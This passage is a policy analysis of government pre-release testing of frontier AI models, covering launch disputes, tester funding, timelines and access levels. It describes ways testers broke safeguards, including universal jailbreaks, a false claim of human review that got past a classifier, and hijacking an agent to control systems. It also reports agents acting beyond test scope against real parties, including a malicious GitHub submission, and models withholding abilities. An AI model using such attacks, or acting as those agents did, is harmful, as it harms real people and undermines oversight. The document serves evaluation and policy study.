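During the preview, CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the description, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the company decided the timing and scope of a release and that any testing was voluntary.

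Altman told CNBC on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Lutnick and Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Altman did not say what the changes were. They could have been major repairs to the safeguards, or changes to the list of early customers and the wording of the announcement.

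Testing did affect the timing in this case. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but it waited while CAISI did more work. CAISI's findings may have mattered much less. Before the preview began, Altman told employees in a memo that he hoped for a broad release a "couple of weeks later", and the wait lasted thirteen days. The launch would have come at about that time whether CAISI had found nothing serious or had found problems that OpenAI could fix quickly. Only a much longer delay or a published result would have shown that the findings decided the date.

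### Releases since the summer

Altman predicted that the next model would go through much more smoothly. Since the administration finalized its unpublished framework in August, no major release has involved a dispute as public as those in June.

In July, the government limited Mythos 5 to approved US organizations. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 only to individuals and organizations that Anthropic says it vetted through its own trusted access programs. The public description of these programs doesn't make clear whether the government agreed to looser terms or still has a say in who is approved.

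UK AISI had repeatedly found holes in safeguards, but in the same month Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after an episode that it attributed partly to failures in security controls and in the model's behavior. eWeek still treated the reason for the exclusion as an open question, because UK AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 despite American restrictions on that model.

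OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were both on the market by mid-November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says the model is available to individual subscribers and to companies, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There is no public sign that government review delayed either model or narrowed the terms of its release.

Outsiders can't conclude much from this quiet, because they can't tell which of two explanations is right. Developers may now bring their models to the government early enough to settle any problem before they announce a release date, in which case testing could be having more effect than it did in June. Or the government may have stopped pressing them.

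### Test results or bargaining?

Safeguards are the best documented part of the record. The models with the worst safeguard results did not meet the strongest response, though they should have if test results had decided these cases.

| Model | What outsiders found in the safeguards | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI built a universal jailbreak in six hours | OpenAI updated the safeguards and launched without UK AISI's confirmation |
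| Fable 5, before launch | UK AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak | Anthropic launched |
| Fable 5, after launch | Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that Anthropic considers minor | The Commerce Department's order took the model offline for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI built universal jailbreaks in every round | OpenAI patched those reported and launched after a 13-day limited preview |

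A universal jailbreak is much more serious than a narrow one, yet the narrow one led to the harsher measure. Some of the difference has innocent explanations. Anthropic had said Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model, so a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might matter more than a large one in a weaker model's. OpenAI also had time to patch the reported jailbreaks before the public launch, whereas Fable 5 was already in use when Amazon's report reached the government. American officials also had no duty to act on British findings. Even so, it is hard to think of a consistent rule about safeguards that would have shut down Fable 5 and allowed GPT-5.6.

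Bargaining appears to have influenced both the order and the terms for lifting it. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior White House official described the order to Politico as "a last resort", used after hours of "begging" Anthropic to engage with the government. That complaint is as much about the company's cooperation as about the model. The terms for lifting the controls also suggest bargaining. Reporting malicious activity might make Fable 5 safer, but the terms also included a promise to coordinate on future models, which does not affect the safety of a model already on sale.

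Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its March decision to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed over who should lead the administration's response to AI, and Axios reported that the Anthropic dispute had made their conflict worse.

The best evidence against a purely political explanation is that OpenAI, which had no such feud with the government, faced its own restrictions two weeks later. The stated reason was the model's capability, and the British results suggest that the concern was genuine. The Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of the administration, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

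But it also argues that OpenAI agreed to the government's request knowing what had just happened to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its situation voluntary. A company can truthfully say that even if it has concluded that refusing would harm it. Whether this amounts to licensing without a law depends on the government's legal powers, but the threat helps explain why a request was enough.

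The government most likely intervened because of what it knew the models could do, then negotiated the terms on which it would step back. Testing supplied part of that knowledge, as did the companies' own briefings and Amazon's report. Testing probably had less influence on the terms, because nobody had said beforehand what result would be good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited launch, that even the administration did not seem to know what a company would have to do to release a model as capable as Mythos. Without a pass mark, CAISI could report that the safeguards were strong, but Lutnick and his colleagues still had to decide whether they were strong enough.

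A few documents would settle much of what remains uncertain. One is whatever the US testers told Anthropic about Fable 5 before June 9. It would show whether they missed the weakness that Amazon later found, or warned of it and the company or the government failed to act. Another is CAISI's findings on GPT-5.6, along with a list of OpenAI's "many changes". CAISI has published no report on either model like its detailed one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its opinion of Fable 5's safeguards is public only because Anthropic quoted it.

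Secrecy can make the public record understate or overstate the effect of government testing on releases. A developer that delays or fixes a model after a private warning may never mention it. But developers also write the system cards, and they have good reason to say more about the flaws they fixed than about the warnings they didn't act on.

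## Do the testers have the people, money and time?

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, split over fiscal 2025 and 2026, raised the total to about $15 million in each of those years. In November, after fiscal 2026 had ended on September 30, ABC News reported that CAISI's allocation was $10 million.

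Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports funding of £66 million a year. Published comparisons with its US counterpart differ mainly because some leave out a loan to the US institute. ABC News counted only $10 million for the US institute and put its funding at one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer counted $15 million in July and found that UK AISI had almost six times as much. Trump's order on testing did not narrow the gap, because it gave several agencies new work but made that work subject to the money Congress had already provided.

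UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts its workforce at more than three times CAISI's. CAISI's budget gives a rough estimate of its size. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary. IFP adds 10% for other overhead, then 10% of that subtotal for contractors and 8% for computing, which brings the total to about $454,000 per employee. At that rate, $15 million would support 33 people and $10 million would support 22.

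The salary is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. IFP thinks senior researchers would need more, which NIST can pay under special hiring rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to join the government for temporary "tours of duty". But there may be no posts for them. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, listed six teams, including cyber, chemistry and biology, none of which was hiring.

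### Three heads since April

CAISI has had three heads since April. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing his onboarding. Commerce chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

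Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios first reported. A Commerce official said he was never meant to stay long, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks, according to Quartz (2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent director. Arvind Raman runs it in addition to NIST, which he took over on June 30. The administration also plans to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, Reuters reported in October.

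Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, told the Commerce Secretary in a letter that the vacancy was dangerous because Chinese models were improving fast (Khanna, 2026). He also cited a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI carried out in July, which is some evidence that testing continued despite the vacancy. UK AISI has an interim director too. The turnover probably harms hiring and CAISI's standing in budget disputes more than it harms the tests already under way.

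### What the NSA adds

The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models, and it is far larger than either institute. Representative Jim Himes said in May that it was "where our real computational brains are", according to Defense One (2026). Neither the number of NSA staff working on the classified benchmark nor the benchmark's cost is public.

The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27 that it wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not say whether any developer had yet provided an unreleased one. Access could also mean that the NSA uses a model for its own work. It has been trying out Mythos on the defenses of US military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. That experience should make its staff good judges of a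 model's hacking ability. But the benchmark covers only cyber, so the NSA's size doesn't help test for biological risks.

### What an evaluation uses up

Most of the cost of an evaluation is skilled labor. In IFP's budget, computing is only about 7% of the total. Elicitation takes many attempts, and staff then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a task properly, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. UK AISI also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it shares with other researchers.

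Comparing models with humans is also expensive. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per expert, or about $175 an hour, it would cost $35,000 to have ten experts each spend 20 hours on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack. In 2024 CAISI avoided this expense in biology by using existing expert scores.

Multiple-choice questions show little about whether a model would help someone in a laboratory. Testers measure that with uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, covers two such trials, long virology tasks, attacks by outside experts and a joint exercise with CAISI. A government tester repeating all of this independently would need biologists, volunteers and a safe way to handle the answers.

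Testing a model that can hack also requires facilities it can't escape. During a set of 122 cyber runs, the AI Security Institute discovered that an agent had submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code. Staff shut down every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They spent the following hours and days reviewing all 122 runs, with automated scans and by hand, and found 19 problem cases in ten of them. A team of five or six people would have had to stop most of its other work to do the same.

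### How many days testers get

Developers sometimes disclose how long outside testers had with a model. The blogger miclchen collected these disclosures in a table in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and used Claude for most of the research and then spot-checked the results. The testers listed include two private organizations, METR and SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

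| Model | Released | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window |
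| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers disclose no dates, so the table may not be typical. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch. The longest the US government is known to have had is about a month, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with it. In September UK AISI had no time with Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic gave comparable American organizations access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

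The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations of the most serious risks. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

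### Are 30 days enough?

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest window in Trump's order barely meets the European minimum. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, evidently cared more about the release schedule than about the time a test takes. He welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could now take part "without delaying new model releases", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

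Thirty days should be enough to run tests that already exist. METR needed three weeks to test GPT-5, and UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. But thirty days is probably too short for work that starts from scratch, such as an uplift trial or a new experiment to follow up on an odd early result. Repairs also take up some of the thirty days, and those on GPT-5.6 took several rounds.

Unless the release waits for testing, testers have to work while the developer is still finishing the model. Testing an early version leaves time to act on the results, but that version may differ from the one the public gets. Results from a near-final version are more relevant but leave less time to fix a serious problem before launch. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, six days before the release. UK AISI faced both problems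 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it got an early snapshot only a week before launch.

A sensible schedule would have testers measure dangerous abilities on an early version over several weeks, then spend a shorter period attacking the safeguards of the release version. The second period would need some spare time for problems such as the configuration fault in UK AISI's copy of GPT-5.5.

Longer tests can delay a developer's launch. Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks" and fears that a "bloated bureaucracy" would hurt America in the AI race, according to Carvao in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. The developer's engineers also have to set up secure access and answer questions. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that fuller access,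 which it defines to include more time, lets evaluators rerun tests and so avoid overstating a danger. This would benefit a developer with a safe model, since a false alarm could delay its launch for longer than the extra tests would.

### Can a small agency be a real check?

CAISI's workload is heavy for its size. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of about eleven weeks. If all five developers with CAISI agreements released models at that pace and each test took 30 days, about two tests would be under way at any time. If its 33 employees were spread evenly over its six teams, CAISI would have five or six cyber specialists to run both tests, build harder ones and examine Chinese models. Testing is only part of its job, since the administration's AI Action Plan gave it seventeen tasks.

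Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, but CAISI may have reported problems that the developers left out. CAISI does have talented staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on aligning models at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people rate its staff among the strongest technical experts in Washington.

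A small agency can test safeguards effectively, because a few skilled people may be enough to break them. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder for such an agency, because it takes a wide and thorough search. So the claim that CAISI is too small is more convincing when the agency has to reassure the public than when it has to raise an alarm.

The number of testers only partly explains CAISI's limited influence. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 in the days before the government took it offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. Fifty more testers would not have changed that if the officials in charge were still free to ignore them.

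One reply is that CAISI can borrow what it lacks. NIST says CAISI is to work on evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. IFP expects tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to come partly from such partnerships, which would reduce the number of specialists CAISI has to hire. The Energy Department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Borrowing is a good way to get rare expertise, but it is less suited to routine work. IFP calls borrowed staff and paid work for other agencies "piecemeal solutions" that would not be enough for even a minimal CAISI.

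*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes a more permanent arrangement, in which the Commerce Department would sponsor a federally funded research center. It argues that no federal institution now has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. CAISI would still need enough experts of its own to judge the center's work.

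Others hope that closeness to the White House will bring in more money, ABC News reports. They have some reason to, because the three senior people leaving CAISI will report to Kratsios and one other official, and Kratsios told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". But Congress decides the appropriation, and in the meantime CAISI will lose those three people.

### What adequate capacity would cost

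IFP based two budgets for CAISI on the tasks in the AI Action Plan, after consulting evaluation organizations and looking at staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies. A "limited" CAISI, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. An "equipped" one, at $84 million a year, could test more thoroughly and more often, and carry out its other tasks. The table compares these budgets with other proposals, using $454,000 per employee.

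| Budget | Per year | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million | 22 |
| House bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's limited CAISI | $26 million | 57 |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's equipped CAISI | $84 million | 185 |
| Estimate by Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor | About $100 million | 220 |

The administration prepared its request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise his bill's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, but "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

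About $84 million looks like the more realistic figure for regularly testing every major model, and it is close to what Britain already spends. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does.

Even $84 million may be too low, because IFP assumes that CAISI's tests can run for many years before they need major updates, freeing engineers for other work. That assumption already looks doubtful for cyber tests. The AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that recent models had outpaced that trend. At that rate, a test that is difficult when CAISI starts building it could be too easy by the time it is finished.

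## What access do testers get, and what do they need?

Even a well-funded tester can examine only what the developer provides. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside testers still depended on developers' discretion and often got only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs to a model and read its outputs but see nothing else. CAISI and UK AISI have had more access than that, but less than some researchers think a release decision requires.

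*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for giving testers deeper access. It compared a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its code. Nobody can try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the tester thought of. Gray-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model, and white-box access opens all of it. The paper also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how the developer built and tested the model.

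### What each kind of access can show

Testers can determine whether someone can make a system do a particular forbidden thing just by querying it, as UK AISI did when it broke the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whatever goes on inside.

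Queries are much better at finding a failure than at showing that none will happen. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no failure. The true failure rate could still be one in 1,000, because a model that failed that often would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a million requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day. Attackers choose requests to cause failures, so their success rate could be far higher.

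Testing a version of the model with its safeguards removed shows what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. In tests it reported in August 2026, UK AISI switched off Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Developers call a version that hasn't been trained to refuse requests "helpful-only".

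Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tester who can read it can often find out why a model failed. If a model gives a wrong answer to a question about growing a virus, its reasoning may show that it lacked the knowledge or that it deliberately withheld the answer. The reasoning may also show that the model recognized the question as a test. But Casper and colleagues cite research that found models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them, so reasoning that shows no sign of withholding or test recognition is weak evidence that neither occurred.

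*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts access to unprotected versions and written reasoning as black-box access too, because the tester still sees only the text that goes in and comes out. Access to output probabilities is a form of gray-box access. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every token that could come next. A tester can use these probabilities to measure how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

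Suppose a model would reveal the key step in making a toxin once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 100 times has a 99% chance of never seeing it. If the tester can see the probability the model assigns to each token, they can feed it the correct step and multiply those probabilities to get the one-in-10,000 figure directly, at least for that wording.

Testers who can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on examples they choose, can find out which abilities its safety training has hidden rather than removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid language models' safety measures. This test matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) or let customers fine-tune it, because other people can then fine-tune it in the same way.

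White-box access includes the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a particular input. Testers can use activations to study what information the model has extracted from the input, regardless of its output. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect answers and look for a slant. Access to activations also lets the auditor check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If it can't, that is stronger evidence against this kind of pandering than finding no slant in the answers.

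With the weights, a tester can also calculate which changes to an input would push the model hardest toward a forbidden answer. These attacks often look like gibberish, so a human would be very unlikely to think of them. White-box access still doesn't guarantee an answer. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect, and that nobody had worked out how to analyze a large model thoroughly.

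Documents help testers decide where to look. If a developer filtered virology papers out of the training data, a biology tester could use an estimate of how many slipped through to judge whether the model is likely to have learned from them. Outsiders can also use the developer's own test reports to avoid repeating work and to check the developer's claims. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

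### What governments have received

Under the agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The word "may" appears to leave the choice to the developer.

The best public descriptions of what testers get in practice date from September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on the web for its user. OpenAI gave UK AISI:

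- prototypes of safeguards it had not released
- helpful-only models
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations
- versions with some protections switched off, so that testers could attack the others separately

The work ran from May 2025 through the two releases that summer, with meetings about once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Toward the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

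Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. It also let them see its classifiers' scores, which can show testers which failed attacks came close to working and are worth building on. The government testers found they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the content. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

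CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how its parts worked together, then attacked the product after its public release. It found two software vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, CAISI could take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

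Both companies say deeper access helped testers find more flaws. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also says the access helped its evaluations. This is plausible, but neither company describes a comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked the extra access, so we can't tell how many of the flaws testers would have found without it.

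Nearly everything on these lists concerns the safeguards. Neither company mentions letting government testers fine-tune a model or study its activations. *Expanding External Access* found in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on any closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private), though these methods had proved the most useful on open models. Governments therefore have better access for attacking a model's safeguards than for finding abilities the model doesn't readily show.

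### Access refused, delayed and restored

UK AISI had trouble getting any early access at first. In the spring of 2024, about six months after the Bletchley summit, four people close to the matter told Politico that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test its next models, although both were about to release them. Anthropic had released new models in March without a British test. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

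Some of this was a matter of setting up procedures. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared models with UK AISI before launch.

In September 2026 the US government became the obstacle to UK AISI's access to new models. That month Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without a UK AISI test, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). On September 24, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

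A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The claim about past policy is hard to reconcile with the record. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 before their releases in June, and Jones reports that it tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out. These tests fit the stated policy only if American testers had gone first each time.

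The request may also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, treats it as the cause, while Stan reports only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with it so far. Anthropic also had its own reason to hesitate, since it had paused some outside cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 misbehaved in UK AISI's tests.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on September 22, two days before Politico's story. UK AISI could then try the public versions like any customer. But by then, as eWeek points out about Mythos 5.1, a tester has missed the period when the developer can change the safeguards before launch.

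Testing in sequence leaves later testers less time, even if nobody refuses access. If a developer allows 30 days before release and American testers use the first 20, the British have ten. A reasonable argument for the American position is that a model that can find flaws in US networks is sensitive, and every additional tester is another possible source of leaks. But UK AISI, whose testers have the stronger public record of breaking safeguards, would start last.

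On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. According to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Butcher attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the restored access includes Google DeepMind's models. Two days later, Conner still listed it as an open question whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

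### Developers' objections and the answers to them

Developers have good reason to fear theft. Somebody who steals a model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. Even partial access can reveal how a model is built: researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, developers should be wary of creating new ways to access their models, but the models could still be stolen if developers refused access to testers.

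The main technical way to protect the weights is to keep them on the developer's servers. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, testers send a procedure, such as an attack that uses the weights or a round of fine-tuning. The developer's system runs it on the model and returns the results, without letting anyone copy the weights. In another version, testers build their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

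Testers could also work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. On-site work is costly but possible now, while remote white-box access still needs development. Casper and colleagues say that designing a system that is both flexible and secure is an open research problem, and *Expanding External Access* adds that the tools for keeping a model private during testing need to handle large computations more efficiently.

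Testers' access also creates a risk of leaks. A list of known weaknesses in the safeguards would help anyone who got hold of it, and a tester who works with several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Contracts can reduce these risks by requiring confidentiality, limiting each tester's access to what the job needs, and providing for a record of who opened which file. American law also requires financial auditors to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them. Government testers don't sell a competing product, but some have worked for developers and may do so again.

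Testing a model without its usual safeguards can affect people outside the test, a risk that confidentiality agreements can't address. Anthropic reports that in nine of 43 runs during UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic had supplied the model without its usual cyber safeguards, and UK AISI had deliberately left it connected to the internet, which was standard for its cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Testers given such a model need to replace the missing safeguards with secure containment, because the testing may otherwise cause the kind of harm it is meant to detect.

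Deeper access can make a test faster, so delay is a weaker objection to it than to longer tests. *Expanding External Access* notes that testers who can see a model's output probabilities need fewer samples to get a statistically reliable result, and that good information about the model helps them interpret results sooner. The developer can reduce the burden on its staff by appointing one person to deal with the testers and by using standard terms instead of negotiating each test. But hundreds of pages of documents are of little use to testers who have only three days.

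Some developers have argued that deep access is unnecessary. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google wrote that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for measuring how often a product makes ordinary mistakes, but much less so for finding rare failures nobody has thought to look for.

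### How much access does each conclusion need?

*Expanding External Access* proposes three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Gray-box access with more information would suit a model with a big jump in ability, and the paper describes this level as clearly feasible for developers. White-box access with comprehensive information might suit cases where the release decision depends on the test result.

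But a release decision can depend on many different findings, and some need much less access than others. The table gives a minimum level of access for each finding, based on what the different kinds of access can show.

| Conclusion | Minimum access | Why less would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can break the safeguards | Queries to the release version | Another version may have different safeguards |
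| The model has a dangerous ability | A version that doesn't refuse, with suitable tools | A refusal hides the ability |
| The safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker | The release version, details of the safeguards, classifier scores and time for several rounds of attack | The attacks may fail only because the testers know too little |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | An unprotected version, its written reasoning and fine-tuning, plus activations if it might be hiding the ability | A low score may come from poor prompts or a model that is holding back |
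| It is acceptable to publish the weights | Everything in the row above, with extensive fine-tuning | Users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards |
| The developer's own safety claims are sound | Full reports and transcripts of its tests | A summary may leave out unfavorable results |

A government can get much of the evidence it needs to stop a dangerous release from an unprotected version of the model and the release version. Developers have already given these to both institutes. Concluding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, especially one it might be hiding, would require a kind of access that no government is known to have had to a closed frontier model. Some draft laws would make access compulsory, but for now developers can refuse.

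Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. CAISI reportedly considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the public can't tell what access CAISI had. Its judgment means much more if it had the classifier scores and ran several rounds of attacks than if it had a few days of queries.

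## Can a test before release find the danger?

Testers with a good budget, plenty of time and full access can still get the wrong answer. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Most causes of this gap make a model look safer than it is, though a few make it look more dangerous.

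### A low score may be the tester's fault

Solving a task usually shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, a better tool or another hour. A capability evaluation therefore gives a lower bound on ability. The difference between that bound and what a skilled user could get the same model to do is called the elicitation gap.

When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, badly formatted commands held the model back. A model's performance depends heavily on scaffolding, the software that supplies its tools, keeps its notes and prompts it to try again. The trade association techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* lists scaffolding among the key factors still improving the most advanced models.

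Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to measure such gains in 2023. Most of the improvements they surveyed, such as better prompting and access to tools, raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Their figures come from much weaker models than today's, but testers still face the same problem, because somebody with a modest budget can improve a model's performance after the official test and release.

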